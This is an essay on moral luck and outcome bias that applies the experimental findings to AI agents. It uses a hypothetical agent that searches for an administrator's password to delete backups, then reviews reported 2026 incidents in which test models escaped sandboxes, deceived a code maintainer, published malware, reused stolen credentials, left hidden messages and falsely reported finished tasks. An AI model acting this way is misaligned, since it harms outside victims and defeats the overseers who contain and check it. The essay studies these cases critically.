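To find out why single-story readers disagreed, Kneer and Machery gave each of 566 people one version of the bath story and asked about the mother's state of mind and the risk. Readers did not think Anna had known more about the danger than Beth. But those who read about Anna put the probability of an accident at 59 per cent on average, compared with 47 per cent for those who read about Beth. They also agreed more strongly that the mother *should have* realised an accident was likely, which is roughly what lawyers mean by negligence.

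This suggests that a death makes the accident seem more probable, which makes the mother seem more negligent and therefore more to blame. Kneer and Machery tested this explanation with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the gap remains after accounting for other factors. In the toymaker story, the gaps in blame and wrongness were no longer statistically significant once they accounted for perceived probability and negligence, but a substantial gap in punishment remained. In the bath story, these factors explained only part of the gap, even for wrongness.

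Mediation analysis cannot establish which judgment people made first. In these studies, participants judged the agent first and answered questions about risk afterwards, so some may have condemned Anna because her son died and then called her negligent to justify it. Kneer and Skoczeń reversed the order in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (2023). Their 169 participants read about a strawberry farmer who spends her flood-protection budget on new kitchens for her workers. In one version the river stays low, and in the other it floods the lodgings and kills a worker and his two children. Participants estimated the risk, then judged the farmer's negligence, then her blame and punishment. Perceived risk and negligence again accounted for most of the gap in blame, but only about a third of the gap in punishment. This makes the chain more plausible, though participants still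 knew the outcome before they estimated the risk.

Other researchers have also found that negligence matters more than the result. Nobes and Panagiotaki (2023) told 300 people about a man who unintentionally kills a suspected intruder with either a bat or a gun. The victim turns out to be either a burglar or a family friend. Participants' judgments of blame, wrongness and punishment depended heavily on how negligent they thought the man had been, and only slightly on the weapon or the victim.

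*They should have known better* describes two studies of a driver, one of them with 341 participants. The outcome of the driver's actions had a fairly small effect on blame and a substantial effect on punishment. Most participants assigned a heavy punishment only if the driver had been negligent and the outcome was also bad. Nagel suggested that culpability corresponds to the mental fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. This fits the answers about punishment quite well, since the product is low whenever either factor is low, but it does not fit the answers about blame.

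### Bias or reasonable inference?

If people assign more blame after a death because they think the risk was higher, whether they are mistaken depends on whether the death is good evidence of high risk, which it sometimes is. Suppose you know that an activity has either a 10 per cent or a 50 per cent chance of killing someone, and you think the two equally likely. Your estimate of the risk is then 30 per cent. You should raise it to about 43 per cent if somebody dies and lower it to about 24 per cent if nobody does. Two sensible people who hear different outcomes will therefore disagree about the risk.

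This defence also explains why people who see both endings judge the mothers alike. They know that the same conduct ended once in a death and once in an ordinary bath, so they have no reason to think one mother took a greater risk than the other. Their equal judgments do not by themselves prove that people who saw only one ending were irrational, because those people had less information.

Kneer and Machery reply that negligence depends on the risk as it stood when the mother, Anna, left the room. A reader may reasonably conclude from the death that the bathroom was more dangerous than it sounded, but the death had not happened yet when Anna left, so it does not follow that she should have known this. Readers who blame her for not knowing are showing hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. I would make an exception if the story left out something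 Anna could see, such as a toy floating in the water, because then the death might be a clue to what she had noticed.

Kneer and Skoczeń tried three ways of reducing this bias. Asking people to estimate the risk before they learned the ending helped somewhat, and so did asking them to imagine a different ending. The most effective way was to have an expert state how probable the harm had been beforehand. Courts sometimes call such experts, and Kneer and Skoczeń think they should do so more often. An earlier study by Kneer and Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde found that outcomes affected how professional judges, too, assessed a defendant's state of mind.

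### What the majority view proves

Kneer and Machery conclude that the philosophical puzzle of luck in results does not arise, because it arises only if people accept both the Control Principle and the claim that the unlucky agent is more to blame than the lucky one. Very few people who compare the two cases accept the second claim.

Most people endorse a principle that forbids judging by results. This is awkward for objectivists who treat the killer's greater blame as an obvious fact that any theory must explain. It is less of a problem for those who, like Hartman, argue for that greater blame on other grounds, and a majority can be wrong about what people deserve. Nagel could also reply that he was describing how we judge in practice. We usually consider one driver or one mother at a time, and the experiments confirm that we do judge by results in those conditions.

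The answers about punishment are harder to interpret. Kneer and Machery say they need not be puzzling, because people may want heavier punishment for reasons such as deterrence. But they asked how much punishment the agent "deserves". Some of the people who gave Anna more punishment may have been objectivists about desert, and others may have had deterrence in mind, but we can't tell from the experiments which explanation applies to whom. The results do suggest that Enoch and Marmor were right to separate blameworthiness from punishment, since many ordinary people separate them too.

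Nearly all these stories are about carelessness, so we can learn little from them about the case of the two gunmen. A reader who learns that Anna's son drowned can revise their view of how careless Anna was, but a reader who already knows that both gunmen aimed to kill has much less to revise. In real cases, though, a result can also be evidence of what someone intended. *Means to an end* (2025) did include attempted harm. It counted an answer as outcome-based if a participant punished an accident or let an attempt go unpunished, and 35 per cent of participants gave at least one such answer. Most participants, then, consistently punished failed attempts, but they may still think a failed attempt deserves less punishment than a successful one.

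### Near misses that look like successes

Outcome bias can also make people too lenient. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people judged managers whose projects had narrowly escaped failure much as they judged those whose projects had succeeded. People who knew about earlier near misses also accepted more risk themselves.

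Some of that confidence may be reasonable, because each project that ends safely is evidence, though usually very weak evidence, that such projects are safe. If a procedure has a 10 per cent chance of disaster each time, three uses in a row will end safely about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A near miss shows that something went wrong and that only luck prevented the harm, so a manager who records it as an ordinary success loses evidence of danger.

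The bath story and the near-miss experiments show that people misjudge how risky conduct was when they know how it turned out. They overestimate the risk after reading about a death and underestimate it after seeing a lucky escape. An organisation that investigates only disasters is likely to make both mistakes, blaming some unlucky employees too much while ignoring equally dangerous conduct that did no harm.

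### Judging machines by results

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, describe experiments by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which roughly 60 to 70 per cent of participants were comfortable blaming an artificial agent for breaking a moral norm. Researchers disagree about how much an action's outcome affects that blame, and the main studies were published before most people had used an AI chatbot.

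*How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), by César Hidalgo and colleagues, compared reactions to people and machines doing the same things in many scenarios, and concluded that we judge people more by their intentions and machines more by their outcomes. J.W. Hong's 2020 experiment on car accidents found a similar pattern. According to *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025), 248 people read about a crash whose victim either survived or died. They blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver, and the difference was greater when the accident was more severe.

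Stuart and Kneer found nearly the opposite. Their 513 participants read about Jarvis, who uses a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or did not. Many local people became seriously ill if the season was dry, but nobody did if it was rainy. Jarvis's knowledge had by far the largest effect on blame. But when people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company, and less than they blamed a robot whose fertiliser had hurt nobody.

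Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect. They suggest that when harm occurs, people want to find a human who can answer for it, so they play down what the robot knew and how much it is to blame. When nobody is hurt, people have no reason to look for a human to hold responsible. Stuart and Kneer also warn that an AI system that learns from people's comments could learn to prefer the more harmful option if people scold it less when it does more harm.

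The evidence for the inverse effect is weak. Each of the twelve versions of the story had only about 43 readers. The difference between the harmful and the harmless robot was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it did not (p = 0.078). The evidence is stronger that people blamed the harmful robot less than the human or the company.

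Differences in study design may explain part of the conflict. Hong's story always included an accident and varied only how bad it was, whereas Stuart and Kneer compared harm with no harm. Jarvis the robot also worked for a farming company that readers could blame instead. Hidalgo and colleagues looked for patterns across many scenarios, which differed in much more than their endings. People can also judge a machine's action to be worse because of its result while blaming somebody else.

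In two more recent experiments, Manoli and colleagues described a human or AI assistant that deliberately installed malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind. In the first, with 720 participants, people judged an unnamed chatbot more harshly than an unnamed human. In the second, with 684 participants, the assistant had a name, and people judged the AI less harshly than the human. One AI's misconduct also lowered participants' opinion of AIs in general, while a named human's misconduct did not affect their opinion of humans in general. These experiments do not isolate outcome bias, because they compared an assistant that intended and caused harm with one that did its job properly. A direct test would keep the AI's conduct the same and change only whether the harm occurred.

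The same test would work on a language model that grades the conduct of other AI systems. A tester could give the model the same record of an agent's actions in two separate sessions, changing only the ending, and check whether the grades differ. The tester could then show it both endings together, or tell it how probable the harm was, to see whether the remedies that help people also help the model.

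## Can an AI agent attempt a wrong, and who answers for it?

Attempting something requires intending it, so an AI agent can attempt a wrong only if it can have intentions. Suppose a company asks an agent to copy its customer records to a new system by midnight. The disk fills up, and the agent issues a command to delete the backups. The command fails because the agent's account lacks permission. The agent then finds an administrator's password in an old file and enters it, but the password expired the day before, so the backups survive. The agent's aim is less clear than that of the gunman whose victim tripped, and so is whether anyone could fairly blame the agent.

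### A thin and a thick sense of intention

Researchers have no agreed formal definition of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that a leading textbook on multiagent systems calls the attempt to write one "the road to hell". For attempts, we only need to distinguish a thin sense from a thick one. In the thin sense, an agent intends a result if it selects steps because they lead to that result and changes them when something blocks the way. In the thick sense, it also understands that the act is wrong and chooses it anyway. The gunman intended to kill in both senses. A fox that tries one gap after another in a henhouse fence intends to get in, but only in the thin sense.

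Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, borrow a thin definition of intention from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A driver who intends to hit a pedestrian watches the road and adjusts his steering to make the collision more likely, which a driver who merely foresees a collision does not do. They would apply the same test to a self-driving car. The agent with the full disk intended to delete the backups under this definition, since it looked for another way to do so when its first command failed.

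Another test separates what an agent intends from the side effects of its actions. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a version by Ward and colleagues, in which we ask whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome had been certain to happen anyway. If something else had been about to delete the backups, the agent would have had no reason to issue its command, so it intended to delete them. But if the customers had been bound to lose access to their old files for another reason, such as a lost encryption key, while the backups still filled the disk, the agent would still have tried to delete the backups. It therefore did not intend the customers' loss, even if it could predict it.

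Ward and colleagues' definition covers only outcomes that the agent causes, so it excludes every failed attempt. To apply it to attempts, we have to drop that requirement and ask only why the agent made its choice. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) reports a definition from Duff that needs no such change. Under Duff's definition, a person acts with the intention of bringing about a result if he wants it, believes that his action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. It is doubtful that some simple learning systems have such beliefs, because they learn which actions earn rewards without any model of what those actions do. It is harder to deny that an agent has something like a belief when it reads an error message and then looks for a password.

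The difference between aims and side effects matters because an agent can do great damage in the course of an ordinary task. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) notes, following Bratman, that agents need not intend every side effect they expect. An agent that tried to free some disk space, and would have ruined thousands of customers as a side effect, did not attempt to ruin them. Harm that serves as a means to the agent's goal is different. Abbott and Sarch imagine a car that steers towards pedestrians to reduce the shadows on the road. They think the car would plausibly count as hitting the pedestrians intentionally.

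Intention in a thin sense, meaning the ability to act on states that work like beliefs and goals, is not enough for blame. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, assume that many existing AI systems have this ability. But they point out that toddlers and many animals have it too, and it is at least an open question whether a toddler can be blameworthy.

Abbott and Sarch propose a middle position for legal purposes. On the theory they adopt, criminal culpability means behaving in a way that shows too little regard for interests the law protects. A company does this if it learns that its waste is leaking into a town's drinking water and carries on as before. They suggest that courts could treat an AI system similarly if its developers had programmed it to consider human interests and it then behaved as though those interests didn't count. They do not claim that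 such a system would be morally to blame. The comparison with a company is also limited, because a company's employees can understand why it is wrong to poison a town, and it is unclear whether anything in the AI system can.

### What logs and stated reasoning can establish

An action log, which records an agent's commands and the responses it received, can be good evidence of thin intention. *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that courts already infer intent from patterns of conduct, and proposes using an AI system's goal-directedness as a substitute for a guilty mind. In our example, the log would contain the refusal, the search for a password and the second command. Merely repeating the first command would prove little, since many programs retry whatever fails. Switching accounts to do the same thing is stronger evidence. Investigators could check the agent's goal by running it again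 with a larger disk. If it left the backups alone, it had probably been deleting them to free up space.

The log is not enough to establish that the agent understood it was doing wrong. An agent that treated the refusal as one more technical fault would look for a password just as a burglar would. Abbott and Sarch suggest attributing knowledge of a fact to a system, for legal purposes, if it would affirm the fact when asked, change its plans on learning that the fact was false, and otherwise act as though it were true. We could use the same approach for knowledge of a rule. If the agent says when asked that it may not delete backups, and conceals deletions only from supervisors who would object, it probably knows the rule exists. That still falls short of understanding in the thick sense, because someone can know that a rule exists and avoid getting caught without seeing anything wrong in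 breaking it.

Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act. If the agent wrote that it was not allowed to delete backups but that the deadline mattered more, this would be some evidence that the prohibition played a part in its choice. It would be weaker evidence than the same admission from a person, because language models learn from text in which people describe temptation and guilt, and can write such sentences whether or not anything similar led to the action. Innocent-looking reasoning does not clear an agent either, because it may leave out whatever determined the choice.

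Agents' reports can also be inaccurate. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener et al., 2026) cites a study in which agents reported completing tasks that the system's state showed were incomplete. If an agent's report conflicts with the log, investigators should normally rely on the log. In our example, then, they could conclude with some confidence that the agent attempted to delete the backups, but not that it knowingly attempted a wrong.

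### When nobody seems to be to blame

If the agent is not to blame, we look for a person who is. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that there may be nobody. He holds that people are responsible only for what they control, and that nobody has enough control over machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. He imagines a vehicle on Mars that learns which ground is easy to cross and then drives into a hole. Its operator did not command this, and its programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle relied on what it had learned on Mars. In another example, a robot dog discovers that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a child.

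This premise is close to the Control Principle, and the two gunmen help show what is wrong with the argument. The gunman did not control whether his victim tripped, but he did control whether to fire. Developers may not control what a learning system does on a particular day, but they control whether to release it, what access to give it and how thoroughly to test it. Matthias concedes something similar in a footnote, where he says that the manufacturer of lifts that adjust themselves to a building's traffic might be responsible for selling them without a proper warning. In Zimmerman's terms, unpredictability may exclude the injury from the scope of a developer's responsibility. It doesn't reduce the degree of blame for a careless release, so a gap in responsibility remains only where everyone took proper care.

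Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, also tries to close that gap. She traces responsibility to the people who decided to delegate a task to the system, including those who designed and approved it and those who used it. They are to blame for an unforeseen harm if they were negligent or if their purpose did not justify the risk. An engineer who gives an agent unsupervised access to a hospital's records to save ten minutes might fail the second test, however carefully they set it up. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) adds that developers can shift responsibility between themselves and users by deciding how much supervision to expect from each.

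Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons could leave nobody responsible for a war crime. A machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would be pointless, and he thought it could also be unfair to punish the people who built or deployed it. John Danaher was more concerned with the public's anger. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) explains that Danaher thought people rely on the law to manage their wish for retribution. If a machine does something terrible and there is no fitting person to punish, the resulting "retribution gap" could erode their trust in the law.

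One reply is that the wish for retribution is misguided. This may be right, but it does not help if the public still wants retribution. Peter Königs replies more practically, pointing out that courts can impose sanctions for forward-looking reasons and that these may satisfy people's desire for justice. Gogoshin accepts that AI systems cannot deserve blame but denies that this creates a new problem, because she thinks our practices of blaming one another were already badly flawed.

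A thwarted action barely creates a retribution gap, because it injures nobody and causes little public anger. The pressure to find somebody to punish will therefore tend to depend on results. A developer whose agent was stopped by an expired password will feel much less pressure than one whose agent succeeded.

### Blaming or punishing the agent anyway

Altehenger and Menges distinguish whether an AI system can be blameworthy from whether it makes sense to blame it, and answer the second question by considering what blame does for us. Blame cannot give current systems what they deserve, because retribution requires harming the wrongdoer and it is hard to see how blame could harm them. But it might change a system's behaviour if its developers used people's complaints to train or reprogram it. It can also start a conversation about what went wrong, even if the system takes no part, just as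 people still discuss the wrongs of slaveholders long dead. People can also use blame to protest and to show others which standards they accept. Altehenger and Menges conclude that we have some reason to blame AI systems, though other considerations may outweigh it.

Their main example is a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over pedestrians' safety. Pedestrians can object to those priorities whether or not the car has hit anyone, so the argument also supports blaming an agent for a thwarted action. It is less clear why they should blame the car. Somebody set its priorities or failed to check them, and pedestrians could protest just as well by blaming the manufacturer, which can change those priorities. Blaming the car might even do harm if it left people feeling they had dealt with the problem.

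Abbott and Sarch ask whether the law should go further and punish AI systems. They begin with an art project called Random Darknet Shopper, a program that received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend in an online marketplace. In 2015 it bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and Swiss police seized the program and its purchases. They focus mainly on harder cases, in which a machine does something that would be a crime for a person but no identifiable person is criminally at fault.

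Abbott and Sarch consider several legal responses to the objection that a machine has no guilty mind. Courts could attribute a developer's state of mind to the system, as they attribute employees' states of mind to companies. Legislators could create strict liability offences for AI systems. Or courts could develop machine equivalents of intention and knowledge. Only the last would be much use against a thwarted action, because if no person meant any harm, there is no guilty state of mind to attribute to the system, and a strict liability offence of causing harm would not apply to an agent that caused none. But Abbott and Sarch describe the machine equivalents as their most speculative proposal.

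They also consider the objection that nothing we do to an AI system could count as punishment, because it cannot find anything unpleasant. They reply that, on Hart's definition, punishment need only involve consequences *normally* considered unpleasant. A court that imprisons someone who wants to go to prison has still punished him. This may justify using the word "punishment", but it does not show that punishing the system gives anyone what they deserve.

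Abbott and Sarch conclude that punishing AI would be coherent but unjustified. It might deter some harm and express condemnation, but it could also burden innocent owners, confuse people about what a conviction means and encourage claims that AI systems have rights. They think modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would bring much the same benefits with fewer drawbacks.

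### If the agent deserves nothing

If today's AI agents can attempt things only in the thin sense and deserve neither blame nor punishment, the argument over whether success deserves more blame than failure does not apply to them. Harm can add to the blame only of someone who is capable of deserving blame. For example, a tree that falls and kills a walker is no guiltier than one that just misses him.

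People still have to decide what to do about the agent. We should take the administrator's password from it whether or not it is to blame, just as we would take the rifle from the insane gunman. The right response depends on what the agent is likely to do next, how bad that would be and which measures would prevent it. Whether the agent succeeded matters only if it helps answer those questions or if there is damage to repair. A thwarted action and a successful one may still call for different responses, but the difference must be justified by something other than what the agent deserves.

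This conclusion applies to current AI agents. Porter argues that future systems could conceivably learn to act out of genuine regard for others and might then bear a small share of moral responsibility. If so, the dispute between subjectivists and objectivists would apply to them too.

### Two careless developers

Moral luck arises again for the people behind the agents. Imagine two developers, Nora and Owen, who work for different companies. Each gives an agent more access to a hospital's records than it needs and skips the same safety test. Both agents run out of disk space and try to delete the backups. Nora's agent fails because the password it found had expired the day before. Owen's agent succeeds, the main copy turns out to be corrupt, and the hospital loses thousands of patients' records.

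Only the agents made attempts. Neither developer wanted anything deleted, so the developers resemble the two drunk drivers more than the two gunmen. They may have been reckless or merely negligent. According to *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a reckless person can foresee harm and does nothing to prevent it, while a negligent person does not consider the probable harm. We can assume that Nora and Owen are alike in this respect too.

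Subjectivists will say that the two developers are equally blameworthy. Enoch and Marmor would point out that neither could foresee more than the other, and Zimmerman would say that Owen is responsible for more things, but not to a greater degree. Katz's comparison of a gunman's bullet to a son who commits a murder also applies, since an agent that chooses its own steps is in some ways closer to the son than to the bullet. If the path of a bullet should not affect how much we blame a gunman, it is hard to see why an agent's luck with a password should affect how much we blame its developer.

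Objectivists have a stronger case here than they had with the agents, because Owen has a conscience and his carelessness has victims. He will probably feel guiltier than Nora, and Moore would take this as evidence that he *is* guiltier. But as Gardner objected, the feeling is evidence only if it is appropriate. Duff's argument that failure leaves an action incomplete does not apply to Owen, because he never set out to delete anything, so the loss did not complete anything he was trying to do.

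One common definition seems to support the objectivists more strongly. *Bad, mad, and cooked* adopts Feinberg's earlier view that people are blameworthy if their faulty actions caused a harm or contributed significantly to it. Taken literally, this would mean that Nora is not blameworthy at all, but it makes more sense as an account of when someone is to blame *for a harm*. That reading leaves open how much blame she deserves for carelessness that hurt nobody, and it fits Feinberg's later proposal for a single homicide offence.

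It seems better to blame Nora and Owen equally, because the objectivists' strongest argument for blaming Owen more rests on a feeling whose accuracy is disputed. Owen still owes the hospital things that Nora does not, such as help reconstructing the records and probably compensation. Wolf would expect him to offer more than he owes. Nora has no loss to make good, but she has no reason to think she was more careful than Owen.

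Baum and colleagues argue that people in charge of an AI agent owe an account of how they instructed and checked it, even if they were not at fault. They call this duty strict moral answerability. It depends on the earlier opportunity to take precautions, so it remains even when a particular action was unforeseeable. In their view, a provider must answer for failures in the system's design, and both the provider and the people in charge can owe a full explanation of the same event.

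Baum and colleagues also discuss outcome luck, holding that the people in charge of an agent are lucky or unlucky in whether their instructions cover the situations that arise. Those people must answer either way, and luck affects only whether their answer justifies what they did, excuses it or leaves them open to blame. Nora and Owen would both have to explain the excessive access and the skipped test, and neither has a good explanation. Owen's patients will demand one, but the patients whose records Nora endangered may never find out.

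If the hospital sues, Owen may say that nobody could have predicted what his agent would do. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) warns that this could make negligence hard to prove. He might also claim that the agent's decision broke the chain of causation between his carelessness and the loss. The article argues that this defence should be available only where someone used a sophisticated trick to get round the agent's safeguards, because developers could otherwise neglect safety and then blame the agent. Owen cannot pass his blame on to an AI agent if such agents cannot be responsible for what they do.

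Nora will find it harder to plead ignorance next time, because she now has a log showing that her agent went looking for passwords. If she changes nothing and the agent deletes the backups a month later, she will have been reckless, even if she was only negligent the first time.

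## How were failed and successful AI actions treated in 2026?

Something like the fictional story of Nora and Owen happened in 2026. During tests of its hacking ability, Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos 5 carried out two supply-chain attacks on real targets, one failed and one successful. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people install or build on.

### The code that a maintainer refused

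The failed attack took place between 25 and 28 July, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It did not specifically tell them to leave outside systems alone or to avoid deceiving people.

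In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change. A GitHub user publicly identified the code as malicious. According to The Record, the agent then rewrote the history of its contribution, called the malicious part an accident and arranged more fake endorsements, but the maintainer refused the code.

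On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Within an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models. They then reviewed the runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions, two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 by Mythos 5. Mythos 5's 17 actions came from nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

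AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it judged that in several cases the agent had come close to succeeding and had failed because people were vigilant. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind, contacted the people affected, and published its account on 4 August. It is now building finer internet access controls and live monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and it is auditing its past tests for similar behaviour.

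### The package that 15 systems ran

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes the successful attack. Mythos 5 was again searching for hidden data in a hacking exercise, this one built with help from an outside firm, Irregular. The usual filters were again off. In its instructions, Anthropic described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

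Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One of them belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Mythos 5 collected the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

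Early in the run, the agent wrote in its reasoning that publishing such a package on the real internet was "NOT okay". It then concluded, on poor evidence, that the internet it could see was simulated, and never reconsidered.

Anthropic discovered all this by searching old records, starting on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into another company. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day, identified the three incidents the next day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed anything. Anthropic dated the earliest of the three incidents to April but did not date the package, so it is unclear how long the package went undetected.

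Anthropic promised to monitor its test records continuously and check outside contractors more strictly. The incidents also led to a temporary halt in training, according to an automated summary, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, which is the match between a model's conduct and what its developers want. It withdrew that judgment in September, admitting that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. When its researchers reran Mythos 5 with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the package attack to recklessness and to biased reasoning, by which it means interpreting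 the evidence in whatever way favoured continuing.

### How the two attacks differed

The two gunmen make the same attempt, and the only difference between their cases is the victim's fall. These two attacks came from the same model with the same kind of filter switched off, but they differed in much more than their results.

The cases differ most in what the developers and testers had told the model. Anthropic's instructions gave Mythos 5 a false reason to treat everything it met as part of an exercise. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, although agents also misbehaved in some runs with working instructions.

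The agents also behaved differently. In AISI's test, the agent deceived identifiable people and covered its tracks when someone objected. In the package attack, the agent did not know the security company existed until the company's scanner installed the agent's code, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence. But success gave this agent the company's credentials, an opportunity the other agent never had, and it chose to use them. Part of the extra harm therefore came from a further step by the agent, not just from luck.

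If we set the results aside, the failed attack looks at least as bad as the successful one. AISI could not be certain when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people, which might have counted in the agent's favour. But in October, AISI reported a follow-up experiment in which researchers repeatedly told the model that its target was a real person unconnected with the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the model attacked just as often. This makes an honest mistake a less convincing explanation, though it does not establish what the agent believed was real in July.

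The attack on GitHub was close to a last-act attempt when the agent submitted its code, since only the maintainer's approval remained. After the maintainer refused, it was more like a series of attempts, which AISI cut short by shutting down the tests.

### OpenAI before and after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI (2026) prompted Anthropic's search by disclosing on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to a hacking test. The agents were supposed to have no access to the open internet.

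OpenAI had seen similar conduct before. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day, blocked a route it knew about and later rebuilt the service, and the hacking tests resumed. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

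The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. An alert at OpenAI followed on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day.

OpenAI responded much more strongly this time. It withdrew the model mainly responsible from research use and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for release. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind. It also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which had not covered the tests in question. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

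This comparison is in one way better than the one between the two Mythos 5 attacks, because one company was responding to a continuing pattern of conduct. OpenAI repaired the service and carried on when agents escaped their restrictions without any known damage to outsiders, but paused training when they damaged another company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

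OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the messages or understand their significance. If so, they did not know how serious the escapes were, and so did not decide that harmless escapes were unimportant. This is hard to check independently. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of May and June is therefore mainly OpenAI's own.

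### Late discoveries and a release held back

Some intrusions remained private for months. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal that holds Medicare statistics. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made this public on 24 September and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. His government reported that the agent had accessed no personal information. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes this case and Google's admission on 18 September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. Google disclosed those hacks after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

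OpenAI has since started a public list of incidents. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian article drawing on Fortune's reporting, counts 19 entries, most of them from May or June. In one week, OpenAI added four incidents from June, three of which it had discovered only in August or September. It rated two of the four critical. In one, an agent changed an organisation's internal system, kept its access after somebody reversed the changes, and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data. In the other, an agent worked around a block to take hospital data from a government website.

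The remaining two did not get that rating. One agent paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet it had found, and another reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. OpenAI may have based its highest rating on either the results or the agents' conduct. The cases that received it had the worst results, but the agents in them had also persisted after someone tried to stop them.

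The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is different because OpenAI acted before any reported harm to outsiders. On 28 September, it announced that it was delaying the model's release because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. The model was much better at completing tasks but had shown unauthorised behaviour.

Anthropic disclosed a smaller failed action on 9 October. Its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages, and on 18 July it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

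| Case | Conduct | Known harm | What stopped it | Delay in detection | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and GitHub | Submitted malicious code and deceived people | None found | The maintainer, then AISI | At most three days | Tests stopped, internet controls tightened |
| Mythos 5 and PyPI | Published a malicious package and used stolen credentials | 15 systems ran it; agent entered one company's systems | PyPI removed the package | Uncertain; found on 24 July | Tests stopped, victims notified, records searched |
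| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Escaped a test and broke into another company | Servers compromised, some private data taken | Hugging Face's security staff and agents | Eight days from the main intrusion to OpenAI's alert; first signs in May | Model withdrawn, training paused |
| OpenAI and Medicare | Got into a statistics portal | No personal data accessed | Not reported | Detection date not reported; public after 14 weeks | Government criticism, wider review by OpenAI |
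| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour before release | None reported | OpenAI's staff | Found before release | Release delayed |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Philadelphia | Sent a false tip about a murder | None reported | Spam screening | Detection date not reported; public after 12 weeks | Training changed |

### Did the responses follow harm, conduct or publicity?

The package that ran on 15 systems and the code that the maintainer refused drew similar responses, so the amount of harm does not seem to have determined how strong the response was. AISI and Anthropic each stopped the tests on the day they found signs of trouble, searched past records, tightened monitoring and published an account about a week later. Both also approached METR for an independent review. Anthropic then studied the model's behaviour in both attacks, and published its analysis of the package in September and of the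 GitHub attack on 23 October. The successful attack also required help for the organisations it had damaged, which the failed attack hardly did.

Anthropic also ranked its own incidents by how the models behaved rather than by the damage they did. In July, it reported that the most serious impact came from an older model, Opus 4.7, which broke into a real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. But in September, Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, because of how far that model had gone and how it had explained away the evidence.

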